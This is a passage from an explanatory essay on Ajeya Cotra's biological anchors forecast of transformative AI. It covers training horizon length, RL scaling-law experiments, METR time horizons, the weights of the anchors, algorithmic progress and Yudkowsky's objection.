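In 2020 there was little evidence either way. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability it had acquired from next-word prediction without any long trials. But Cotra pointed out that a person could do most of these tasks in under a minute from the description alone. She thought meta-learning's success had been limited because models were too small, horizons were too short, or both.

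### Ways to shorten the horizon

After the biological argument, Cotra gives several reasons why developers might be able to use a much shorter horizon, most of them from machine-learning practice.

A developer can build knowledge of long-term consequences into short-term feedback. In imitation learning, a model learns to produce behavior that is hard to tell from an expert's. The expert may have needed years to find out what works, but the model can get immediate feedback from comparing each step with the expert's. Human ratings can also supply this kind of feedback. Cotra compares this to raising small children, who mostly seek adults' immediate approval and get it for doing homework and brushing their teeth, which benefit them much later. Human ratings work best if judging an action is easier than performing it. A small model can then learn to predict people's ratings from relatively few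 examples, and the developer can use it to score a much larger model many times.

Some problems that seem to need a long horizon can also be turned into short-horizon ones by splitting them into steps. Someone deciding whether to sell a company can usually explain the choice as a chain of simpler judgements about the offer, the company's value and its chances of finding more customers. A developer could train a model on steps of that size, have it string many of them together, and then train it to give the final answer directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way, by searching through many possible moves and then training its network to imitate the results of the search.

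Some skills learned on short-horizon tasks may carry over to longer ones. Cotra expects that a large enough model trained on arithmetic problems of increasing length would eventually solve problems of any length, because learning the rules is the most natural way to do well. She also notes that people pursue goals that extend well beyond one generation, although evolution never selected them over trials longer than a generation. Both examples count against assuming that H must be as long as the tasks a model will perform.

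A task may also contain so little long-horizon material that it hardly affects the average. Cotra gives the example of a simulated body that must learn to control many joints in order to walk, and must also discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Learning to walk takes many examples with quick feedback. The rule "keep going left" is simple and takes very few examples, though each is 10,000 steps long. With N short examples and M long ones,

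H = (N × 1 + M × 10^4) / (N + M)

A million short examples and ten long ones would give an H of only 1.1 steps.

Dota 2 may be a real example of this. A typical game lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system played well with a horizon of about two minutes. Cotra attributes this largely to its skill in fast-paced fighting, which made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. The example shows that a model can win at a task without mastering its longest-horizon part. It is weaker evidence about jobs that consist mostly of long-term strategy, and a 20-minute game is far shorter than a horizon of years.

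Some valuable work has a naturally shorter horizon. A venture capitalist's job includes many separate decisions about new companies, and parts of law, medicine and computer security also consist of short, self-contained cases. In other work, the outcome takes a long time to appear, but the model only has to act at the start. The developer can simulate the rest, which should take less compute than running the model throughout.

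Cotra thinks developers would need years to build the tools and experience required to use these methods fully. She finds a horizon of a few minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020, and says a more accurate version of her model would raise the probability of short horizons over time. Her model leaves this out, so if the methods work as she expects, it overestimates the computation needed in later years.

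### Training on a mixture of horizons

A transformative model would probably learn different skills over different lengths of time, so the horizon length H has to be an average. A StarCraft player uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game and strategy over the whole game. A language model gets far more practice at grammar than at keeping a character consistent through a novel. Cotra describes three views of what that average would be.

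On one view, nearly all the difficulty is in learning to predict, where feedback is constant. A model that predicts well would then need very little further training for other tasks, so H would stay short. This view still allows for a lot of long-horizon practice. With Cotra's central values, the model needs 6.5 × 10^14 data points. If each lasted one subjective second, a developer could add about 20 million trials, each a subjective year long, before doubling the training compute.

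The opposite view is that a fixed share of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, must come from the longest tasks, especially learning complex skills over months or years. H is then at least that share multiplied by the horizon of those tasks. If 1% of the data points last a year each, H is at least 3.7 days, which is in the medium band. If 10% do, H is at least five weeks, which is in the long band.

Cotra raises the possibility that the size of this long-horizon share can be inferred from the human genome. The genome holds far less information than the brain's synapses could store, so there may be relatively little to learn over periods of years. She is skeptical, however, because a mouse genome is about the same size. If that amount of information determined the cost of teaching a small model to learn video games, training one would have cost less than $3 million in 2020, yet researchers had tried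 to build models that could learn this kind of skill and none had succeeded.

On the third view, the amount of data needed falls steadily as the horizon gets longer. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. A high q means short-horizon practice carries over well to longer tasks, so training requires few long examples.

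Cotra gives the results of this model for two values of q. Both can be reproduced with ten horizons, from 1 second to 10^9 seconds in steps of ten, where the longest takes all the data that is left:

H = q × [1 + 10(1 − q) + 10^2(1 − q)^2 + … + 10^8(1 − q)^8] + 10^9(1 − q)^9

When q is 0.2, the longest horizon gets 0.8^9, or 13%, of the data. It contributes 134 million seconds to the average and the nine shorter horizons contribute about 4 million, so H is 138 million seconds, or 4.4 years. When q is 0.8, the longest horizon contributes 512 seconds and the shorter ones contribute 409, so H is 921 seconds, or about 15 minutes.

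| q | Share of data at the longest horizon | H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds |

Each horizon is ten times longer than the one before and has 1 − q times as many data points, so it contributes 10(1 − q) times as much to H. The contributions grow with horizon length if q is below 0.9 and shrink if it is above. At q = 0.8, only one data point in two million has the longest horizon, but those points account for more than half of the training time.

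H also depends on the longest horizon chosen. Lowering that horizon from 10^9 to 10^8 seconds reduces H by a factor of eight when q is 0.2 and by a factor of two when q is 0.8.

Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the training requirement from about 6 × 10^33 FLOP to 9 × 10^38 with the other inputs at their central values. Switching to Chinchilla's data ratio has a far smaller effect, and there is no experimental estimate of q. Cotra began her research most sympathetic to the view that long horizons dominate and ended it very uncertain. She thinks differing intuitions on this question are an important reason the people she talked to disagreed about when transformative AI will arrive.

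### Experiments on horizon length

Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gets rewards that may arrive long after the actions that earned them, offers a way to test part of this. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), Hilton, Tang and Schulman looked for scaling laws in this kind of training and discussed what their results meant for Cotra's framework. All three worked at OpenAI, and Hilton also took part in the discussion of Chinchilla.

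They trained networks of many sizes on simple video games from a collection called Procgen, a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task based on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Game scores do not improve smoothly with training, so they measured performance by the least computation that any of their models needed to reach a given score. This measure followed a formula of the same form as Kaplan and colleagues' law for language, with the number of interactions with the game in place of the amount of text.

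To see the effect of the horizon alone, Hilton and colleagues used the digit task. The network labels one digit at a time and immediately gets a reward of 1 for a correct label or 0 for a wrong one. The natural horizon is therefore a single step. They lengthened it artificially by having the training algorithm credit each label with the rewards for later digits as well. A discount rate, γ, set how quickly that credit faded, and they related it to a horizon of h steps by

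γ = 1 − 2 / (h + 1)

At h = 1, γ is zero and each label gets credit only for its own reward. At the longest horizon tested, 256 steps, γ is about 0.992. The digits come in random order, so later rewards don't depend on the earlier label. A longer horizon therefore adds noise and makes it harder to tell whether a label was right.

Hilton and colleagues worked out how much noise to expect. Under simplifying assumptions, the variance of each update to the network is approximately

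Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the noise in the task itself and Π depends on the noise from misplaced credit. The second term is zero when h is 1 and grows almost in proportion to h when h is large. A developer can cancel out a doubling of the variance by using twice as much data for each update. The number of samples needed should therefore be a constant plus a term proportional to h.

Hilton and colleagues counted how many digits each network had to label before it reached 99% accuracy, to test whether that number rises in a straight line with the horizon length h. The counts followed the predicted line closely, though less so for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the counts fell as h rose, which Hilton and colleagues think was probably caused by poorly chosen training settings.

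The constant matters because it can hide the effect of the horizon. Suppose a task needs a constant 1,000 units of data plus one unit for each step of the horizon. Raising the horizon from 1 to 100 steps then increases the total by only 10%. Raising it from 10,000 to a million steps, also a hundredfold increase, multiplies the total by 91. Hilton and colleagues don't know whether any realistic tasks have horizons long enough to make the constant negligible.

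The paper's section on forecasting compute says the result "validates and refines" Cotra's analysis. Cotra defined the horizon length, H, as whatever multiplies the data requirement, so it includes the effects of rare or noisy rewards as well as delayed feedback. The experiment isolates the delay and shows that the multiplier need not grow in proportion to it. Someone who sets H at 3 × 10^7 seconds because a company's results take a year to appear could be overestimating the data requirement, even if the other inputs are right.

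In the same section, Hilton and colleagues report large differences between tasks. For the most efficient use of computation, a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times more training on Dota 2 than on the digit task with a one-step horizon, which is slightly more than the width of one of Cotra's bands. In earlier work on prediction, Henighan and colleagues (2020) found a factor of only about 20 between small images and language. Hilton and colleagues think horizon length is a plausible explanation for the variation in their results. They suggest that differences in how much computation the networks performed per parameter also explain some of the variation, though not all of the gap between Dota 2 and the digit task.

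Their exponents are less reliable. The best model size grew as computation to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8, which corresponds to an α from 1.5 down to 0.25 in the data law. The Chinchilla experiments gave a power of about 0.5 for language. Hilton and colleagues warn against taking their values literally, because they did not tune a separate training run for each computation budget and some of the larger networks were undertrained. They say careful measurements might give 0.5 for every kind of task, but consider their evidence inconclusive.

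The experiments also support the claim that gradient descent learns much less efficiently than people do. Hilton and colleagues estimated that even an infinitely large network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person to learn Dota 2. For StarPilot, a Procgen shooting game, the factor was about 10,000, although people already know how to recognize objects on a screen. A network that had learned useful skills beforehand should do better than these, which started from nothing.

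The digit task leaves out the hardest part of a long-horizon problem, which is finding a long sequence of correct actions before getting any useful feedback. The network's reward for each label doesn't depend on what happened before. Emadi (2026) studied a setting closer to a long-horizon problem, in which a learner must work out from the final result alone which stage of a long process, such as a manufacturing line or AI reasoning, caused it. He proved that the number of samples needed to trace a result to an early stage grows exponentially with the number of stages in between, and that running many attempts in parallel helps very little.

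If a transformative model had to learn from final results alone, a multiplier proportional to the horizon could therefore be far too low. But Emadi's limit applies only to learning from final results, and most of the methods Cotra lists for shortening the horizon provide feedback along the way. The horizon's effect on training compute depends heavily on whether such feedback is available.

Cotra's formula also assumes that one data law holds for every task, with only H changing. In October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind put scaling laws for reinforcement learning to a stricter test in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained networks on StarPilot and on Craftax, a game of exploration and combat, and checked whether laws fitted to small training runs predicted the results of larger ones.

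The researchers fitted the scaling laws for model size and performance to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP. At 10^18 FLOP, the predicted best model size was 31% too high for StarPilot and within 3% for Craftax. They then used the laws to plan runs of 10^19 FLOP. The resulting Craftax model scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published result, although it used over 30 times as much data. They measured performance with a version of the Elo ratings used in chess, and at 10^19 FLOP the predictions were off by about 11 percentage points in one model's win rate against another.

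These are good predictions, but the pattern in Craftax was not smooth. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, worse at 3 × 10^14 and better again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the networks first learned to fight enemies, then largely stopped fighting once they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more. Replacing one skill with another doesn't require a larger network, so the smaller one benefited from training on more data for the same computation.

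They use this result to argue against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary environments, but in their conclusion they say only that a single universal law may not apply. The evidence supports the weaker claim better, since it comes from one training algorithm and two games, one of which scaled smoothly. The fitted laws also imply that data should grow as model size to the power of about 1.3, compared with about 1 for language. A developer training a model in simulated worlds for years at a time might therefore need a different exponent α as well as a longer horizon H.

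The study does not show what that H would be. Zheng and colleagues used a discount rate of 0.999 throughout, which corresponds to a horizon of about 2,000 steps by Hilton and colleagues' formula. Their largest runs were 12 orders of magnitude smaller than Cotra's median for the short horizon.

### The difficulty of measuring H

In Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Villalobos concluded that forecasters probably can't use horizon length to estimate training compute in practice, mainly because horizon length is so hard to determine. He called this conclusion weak. The theory gave some support to the idea that longer horizons require proportionally more data, but the experiments were inconclusive.

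Villalobos saw two ways to estimate horizon length. In the first, a laboratory would train many models on the task and fit a scaling law, which would show how much more data the task needs than language does. This takes many experiments and careful tuning, and even OpenAI had made mistakes in its own. Villalobos thought only a handful of organizations could do it, and only for existing training methods. A forecaster thinking about 2040 needs the horizon length for methods that nobody has invented yet.

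The other way to estimate horizon length is to guess from the task itself how long its feedback takes. Villalobos expected this to overestimate the requirement. Someone learning to run a company gets most of the relevant feedback long before the annual results, from conversations, sales and mistakes that become apparent within days. Nobody knows how to divide such a job into shorter parts or how much each part matters.

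Techniques that move training from long tasks to short ones, such as starting a model on easy versions of a task or first training it on a different task with faster feedback, add to the problem. Villalobos suggested giving each phase of training its own horizon and adding up the compute. For a language model, the first phase would be next-word prediction, with a horizon of one word, and the second would be training on human ratings, with an arguably longer horizon. He had not tested this idea, but thought it could be tested with relatively simple experiments.

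In the discussion below the post, Villalobos said that forecasters could still spread their probability over a wide range of horizons, as Cotra did. He doubted that a more refined estimate would be worth the effort. If anything, he would lean toward shorter horizons, because developers had already turned many long-horizon tasks into short-horizon training problems.

### METR's time horizons

AI systems can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2020, which might seem to provide the missing measurement. The research organization METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and tests AI models on the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as updated in May 2026, puts the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

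Sixteen hours is 57,600 seconds, in the upper half of Cotra's medium band. But H concerns feedback during training, while METR's time horizon describes the tasks a finished model can do. A model could learn to do 16-hour tasks from feedback that arrives every second, or it could need feedback on whole tasks.

METR's figure stands for the amount of human labor a model can replace with a 50% success rate, not the time the model spends on a task, and models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve (METR, 2026). The estimates are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, METR's central estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is best read as a lower bound.

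The time horizon does provide indirect evidence about H when combined with how developers train language models. Most developers begin with next-word prediction on huge amounts of text and then use reinforcement learning, in which feedback may come only after a whole answer or task. It is very unlikely that every data point in such a process lasts 16 hours. A person reads about 200,000 words in that time. If each of GPT-3's data points had been that many words instead of a single token, its training would have taken about 6 × 10^28 FLOP and cost about $600 billion at the price of computation Cotra assumed for 2020.

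Developers have therefore trained models that can do many tasks lasting several hours, using an average H that was probably far shorter than the tasks. This is expected if short-horizon skills carry over well, and it favors a high q in Cotra's model of mixed horizons. It also weakens the case for setting H equal to the length of a model's intended tasks.

How far to lower H is less clear. H is an average that depends on how much of the training data has late feedback and how late that feedback comes, and METR's tests measure neither. If developers extended models' time horizons by training them on increasingly long tasks, H may have risen too. METR's tasks also come largely from software work, where a program that fails to run reveals a mistake early. Many other jobs have no such check.

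A 16-hour time horizon also doesn't establish that a model can learn as efficiently as a person, which is the first premise of the generation-time argument. METR measures task length by how long skilled people take, and those people have already spent years learning their trade. A model could match them on a 16-hour task by drawing on what it learned from enormous amounts of text, and still be unable to master an unfamiliar field over several months.

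## Machine-learning evidence in the other inputs and weights

Apart from the data law and the horizon length H, Cotra's compute requirement depends on the brain estimate, the adjustments she makes to it, the number of parameters and the weights of the anchors. According to Epoch AI, she starts each anchor with a distribution based on biological evidence, adjusts it using her intuitions and evidence from current machine learning, and then decides how much weight to give it. For the lifetime anchor, the adjustments multiply the biological figure by 10,000.

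### Brain compute and the efficiency adjustment

The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain is the most biological number in the formula. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several estimation methods. He asked how much computation would be enough to match the brain's abilities, which is slightly different from how much the brain performs. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software.

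Cotra multiplies this by ten to get F. In a 2022 review, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes two kinds of evidence for the increase.

One is a comparison by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, between several human technologies and things in nature that do the same job. By Cotra's account, the human versions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. She thinks the computation a model performs while running is more like a device's energy use than its manufacturing cost, so the energy gap is the relevant one for F.

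The other kind of evidence compares AI systems with animals. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, performs about as much computation when running as a honeybee's brain, and Cotra finds the two about equally impressive. Alexander objects that their abilities are so different that it isn't clear what they are supposed to be impressive at. When Cotra weighs the anchors, she similarly notes that her framework implies the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She says this is "not obviously inconsistent" with what people observe, but the comparison is so loose that it could reveal only a very large error.

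The adjustment affects training compute more than its size suggests, because the data law amplifies any change in F. Cotra allows for a transformative model being about three orders of magnitude larger or smaller than her central adjustment implies. Changing F by three orders of magnitude changes training compute by more than five, which is a bigger change than moving from one of her horizon bands to the next. The starting figure comes from neuroscience, but converting it to a model's size depends on how well engineers do compared with evolution and on impressions of the AI systems of 2020.

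### Parameters from existing networks

For the neural network anchors, Cotra converts F to a number of parameters using the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. In a simple network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. A simple network that uses twice as much computation therefore has twice as many parameters. Other designs use more computation per parameter, but the ratio generally stays the same as a given design gets bigger. Typical networks use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per forward pass. Some image-processing models have higher ratios, but Cotra thinks they are less representative of a transformative model.

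Cotra also has to estimate how many forward passes the model makes per second, which she bases mostly on humans. A synapse fires between 0.1 and 2 times a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, so a language model that handled one token per pass would need a few passes a second to keep up with them. Human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds suggest 4 to 10 passes a second. She settles on a range of 0.1 to 10, which gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model with an F of 10^16 would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters.

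The logarithmic midpoint of that range is 10^15. Cotra uses about 3 × 10^14 because she expects developers to limit the number of parameters so that their models need less data.

Cotra's figure is close to the number of synapses in the brain, which is between 10^14 and 10^15. The match mostly results from how she calculated the figure, so it is weak biological confirmation. The brain estimate is itself roughly one FLOP per second for each synapse. Cotra multiplies that by 10 and divides by about 30, so the result was bound to be near the number of synapses.

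The ratio reflects how networks are usually designed, and some designs depart from it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did an enormous amount of computation with few learned parameters. GShard, a Google language model from 2020, does little computation per parameter because it uses only a small fraction of its parameters in each forward pass. Cotra's range for the ratio spans four orders of magnitude, which changes training compute by 3.2 orders of magnitude when the exponent α is 0.8. That is less than half the effect of Carlsmith's equally wide range for the brain.

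The genome anchor requires the most extreme departure. With 7.5 × 10^8 parameters and an F of 10^16, each parameter would have to take part in about 13 million FLOP per subjective second. Cotra doubts that researchers could design such a model quickly. She argues that if small networks of this kind worked well, researchers would already be using them to save on training. It is also unclear whether gradient descent could find good values for so few parameters when so much computation depends on each one. She also has doubts about using the genome's size to infer the long-horizon share of the data, again based on what researchers have failed to achieve so far. In both cases, she judges a biological hypothesis by how well it fits experience with neural networks.

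### Adjustments to the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor does not use the data law, and its starting figure of 10^24 FLOP is a simple biological estimate. That figure is about three times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Cotra's first reason for multiplying this figure by 1,000 comes from machine learning. If a lifetime is a billion seconds, GPT-3 had about 100 lifetimes of experience, OpenAI's Dota 2 system had 200 and AlphaStar had 10,000. None of these models was transformative, and Cotra doubts that a more capable model would need less data.

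These comparisons cover only data. GPT-3 was trained on 100 lifetimes of text but used less computation in total than a brain does in one lifetime, because it performs far less computation per word. A model with Cotra's F of 10^16 would use 10^25 FLOP in one lifetime of experience and 10^27 in 100. The latter figure matches her median before she rules out low values, although she did not calculate it this way.

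One of Cotra's other reasons is that training resembles manufacturing more than daily operation, so Christiano's larger gap of three to five orders of magnitude may apply. Another, from biology, is that babies may be born with a feel for faces, language or physical objects that a model would need extra training to acquire. She also notes that an inefficient design counts twice in the neural network anchors. This reason applies the logic of the data law to an anchor that doesn't use it.

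Cotra gives the adjusted figure a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, with a long tail toward larger amounts. This spread still leaves a good deal of probability on training runs that companies could already afford in 2020.

### The AlphaStar cut-off

AlphaStar, the largest training run of 2019, used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra reasons that if a training run of that size, or one a few orders of magnitude bigger, could produce a transformative model, some company would probably already have trained one, or at least built models of huge economic value. She therefore reduces the probability of low compute requirements for every anchor.

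Requirements below 10^23 FLOP get a probability of zero, and those above 10^27 keep their full probability. In between, the reduction shrinks steadily on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10^25 FLOP, halfway between the limits on that scale, keeps half of its probability. Cotra then rescales each distribution so that it adds up to one. Together, these steps raise the lifetime anchor's median tenfold.

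The evidence here is partly about machine learning and partly about markets. AlphaStar is direct evidence that one training method did not produce a transformative model with 10^23 FLOP. Nobody had tried 10^26, so the argument that 10^26 would not be enough depends on whether companies would have paid for it if it were likely to work. At the price Cotra assumes for 2020, 10^27 FLOP would have cost $10 billion. Probably nobody was confident enough in scaling then to spend close to that much, whatever the true requirement was. Cotra says she doesn't believe markets are always efficient, but she would still expect AI companies to be worth far more if the lifetime anchor were right.

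The cut-off removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's original probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The other four anchors each lose less than 5%. Cotra accounts for these losses when she weights the anchors, and describes the evidence against the lifetime anchor as almost a factor of two. A 30% loss alone would justify a factor of about 1.4.

### The evolution anchor

Cotra leaves the evolution anchor's median at its biological total, despite having good reasons to lower it. Natural populations are as large as their habitats can support, which is probably far more animals than an efficient search for intelligence would need. An animal's survival also depends heavily on luck, while a developer could test for the desired abilities directly.

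The evolution anchor's median is a biological estimate, but she leaves it alone partly because of an estimate derived from the data law, the long-horizon anchor's median of 10^38. Lowering the evolution median by several orders of magnitude would put it below that figure. She thinks this would be odd, because the evolution anchor is meant to cover the case where developers' training methods turn out to be less efficient than gradient descent. She also expects some machine-learning researchers to think training would take even more computation than evolution did, and mentions that she may have underestimated the biological total by ignoring what came before true neurons.

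Machine-learning results also affect the probability Cotra assigns to the requirement exceeding the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP. By her estimate, AlphaStar's training run used less computation than our ancestors' nervous systems performed in a second. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. Cotra concludes that developers can beat evolution by a wide margin on at least some abilities, and she assigns only 10% to the requirement being higher than the anchor, though she says 25% would also be defensible. Her forecast assumes that if the requirement is this high, transformative AI will not arrive this century.

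### The weights

The table shows where each anchor's inputs come from, how much weight Cotra gives it and how much of its probability the AlphaStar cut-off removes.

| Anchor | Weight | Source of the computation figure | Adjustment to the median | Source of the parameter count | Data law | Removed by cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | Brain estimate, over 10^9 seconds | × 1,000 | Not needed | No | About 30% |
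| Short horizon | 20% | Brain estimate | × 10 | Existing networks | Yes | About 10% |
| Genome | 10% | Brain estimate | × 10 | Human genome | Yes | Under 5% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | Brain estimate | × 10 | Existing networks | Yes | Under 5% |
| Long horizon | 15% | Brain estimate | × 10 | Existing networks | Yes | Under 5% |
| Evolution | 10% | Ancestors' nervous systems | None | Not needed | No | Under 5% |
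| None of the six | 10% | – | – | – | – | – |

The four anchors that use the data law have a combined weight of 75%, or 83% of the total weight on the six anchors. (Epoch AI's summary gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, the reverse of Cotra's Part 3, but the total is the same.) The brain estimate affects anchors with 80% of the weight, because the lifetime anchor uses it too. Three quarters of the forecast therefore depends on both neuroscience and scaling evidence.

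Cotra sets the weights by judgement. She begins with the long-horizon anchor, which she calls a "naive default" because it assumes a model somewhat larger than the brain, a typical ratio of computation to parameters, the usual growth in data and no shortcuts around long training episodes. She gives an 80% probability that the requirement is no higher than this anchor implies, though she can see how someone might put the probability closer to a third. Her main reason is that simple versions of gradient descent have already produced many useful abilities, including language skills that a transformative model would probably need. Models still lack some abilities, such as learning new skills quickly, but she thinks this could be because they are too small.

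She then divides the 80% among the anchors. The medium horizon gets the most, because she finds it plausible that better training methods could shorten a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude. The short horizon gets 20%, partly because several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute. The lifetime anchor gets 5%, a low weight that rests partly on the data law even though the anchor doesn't use it. The anchor implies a training run far smaller than the law gives for a brain-sized model, even with a horizon under one second. Believing it requires expecting either a model much smaller than the brain or a sudden large improvement in how efficiently models learn.

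The long-horizon weight of 15% is the remainder of the 80%, and the evolution anchor's 10% is the remainder of the 90% she assigns to all six anchors. The weights affect the spread of dates more than the middle. Alexander reports in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast.

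### Algorithmic progress

Cotra assumes that better algorithms halve the 2020 requirement every two to three years, so a FLOP becomes about 30% more useful each year. She wrote that she had done very little research on this input and spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model.

Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI. They took six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. For certain mathematical optimization problems, they found a halving time of about 13 months over 21 years. Christiano read an earlier survey of six fields by Katja Grace as suggesting halving times of 13 to 36 months.

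Cotra chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown found because researchers can work directly on a well-defined test such as image recognition, but not on a transformative model, which doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to disagree with the size of her adjustment.

Alexander's retrospective traces the forecast's main error to this choice. He draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used Epoch's data to check Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model. Epoch estimates that algorithmic progress is a factor of 3.0 a year, an increase of 200% instead of 30%. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which is computation adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. By Crox's figures, it grew by a factor of 10.7. On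 a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the difference. Most of the rest comes from companies buying more computation and training for longer than the two models assumed.

Cotra's downward adjustment explains only part of the error. Without it, the image-recognition result would have given a factor of about 1.7 a year, closing about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0 on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the gap comes from treating image recognition as a guide to progress in general. Alexander says later research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between tasks. AlexNet's level of performance had become an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the big improvements for reaching it, while many remained to be found for frontier AI.

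Measured progress in algorithms depends heavily on the target chosen, as in the case of chess. In a discussion that Alexander reproduced in 2022, Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship with a modern one. Twenty years of better algorithms would have let a team win in 1995 with about 50 times less computation, an improvement of only about 22% a year. But if the target is the level of play in 2015, the old algorithms basically can't reach it with any amount of computation, so the measured contribution of algorithms is enormous. A transformative model is a target beyond anything developers have reached, so it is hard to say which rate applies.

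The rate makes a large difference when converting recent training runs to 2020 terms. The table shows how much computation it would have taken with 2020 algorithms to match a hypothetical 2025 training run that used 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Growth per year | Growth over five years | Equivalent FLOP in 2020 | Years to cut the requirement tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (Cotra) | 3.7 | 2 × 10^27 | 8.8 |
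| 1.7 (image recognition) | 14 | 7 × 10^27 | 4.3 |
| 3 (Epoch) | 243 | 10^29 | 2.1 |
| 6 (twice Epoch's factor) | 7,776 | 4 × 10^30 | 1.3 |

At Cotra's rate, this training run falls short of the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP. At Epoch's rate, it is ten times that median but only about one-eightieth of the short-horizon median. At a factor of 6 a year, it is within a factor of three of the short-horizon median.

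The conversion also affects the AlphaStar cut-off. If developers have trained models on this scale without a transformative result, Cotra's reasoning now rules out far more than it did in 2020. At Epoch's rate, it would rule out over half of what remains of the lifetime anchor, along with the lower part of the short-horizon anchor.

Errors in the biological inputs also shift the forecast date less when effective compute grows faster. Changing the brain estimate by an order of magnitude changes training compute by 1.8 orders of magnitude for the neural network anchors. Closing that gap takes about 3.2 years if effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, and 1.8 years if it grows by a factor of 10.7.

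Alexander had missed the importance of this input in 2022, when he tried changing several of Cotra's assumptions at once. He removed the genome anchor and weighted the other five equally, halved the requirement every 1.5 years instead of every two to three, and assumed slower falls in hardware prices, slower economic growth and much less spending on AI. The median date moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes did not do much. But faster algorithmic progress brings the date forward and the economic changes push it back, so their effects partly cancelled out. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra used single values for algorithmic progress and hardware prices instead of distributions, which made the forecast overconfident.

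Using Epoch's figures, Crox found that Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 instead of the original 2043. Alexander takes this as a sign that the rest of the framework was sound, since 2030 is close to what many people now expect, but those people could be wrong. Researchers can check the growth rates against six years of data, but they can't check the 2020 requirement until someone trains a transformative model. This is partly why the largest error found so far is in a machine-learning input.

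### Yudkowsky's objection

If the biological numbers carry no information about AI, Cotra's forecast rests only on its machine-learning evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, argued something close to this in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten quotes the essay at length.

Yudkowsky starts from a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, when computers would match the brain's processing power. Moravec was nearly right about the hardware, which in 2008 reached the level he had projected. Yudkowsky thinks the forecast failed because Moravec had no reason to expect an AI to need the same amount of computation as a brain. He compares it to predicting that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts,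 roughly the power a brain uses. People can see that this would be silly because they know how differently brains and computers use energy. They know much less about how either one turns computation into thought, so, he argues, they can't infer from the brain's computation how much an AI would need.

Cotra's method gives the brain a more limited role than Moravec's did. The data law gives the data requirement for a model of any size, but calculating a compute requirement means choosing a particular size, which Cotra takes from the brain. Karnofsky's summary on Cold Takes describes the method as applying the usual patterns in training costs to a model as big as a human brain. The claim about how training costs grow comes from experiments on AI, so Yudkowsky's objection does not affect it.

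His objection still applies to the choice of size. If a model with 100 times less computation and 100 times fewer parameters could be transformative, the medium-horizon median would fall from 3 × 10^34 to about 8 × 10^30 FLOP, which is below the current short-horizon median. No scaling law can rule this out, because none gives the size at which a model becomes transformative.

Christiano's comparisons give some reason to think nature is a useful guide. If human designs typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as natural ones, a rough guess for an artificial brain would be between 200 watts and 20 kilowatts. But Christiano could only compare technologies that people had already learned to build. With an AI design that nobody has thought of yet, the gap could be much larger, or the design could use less energy than the brain.

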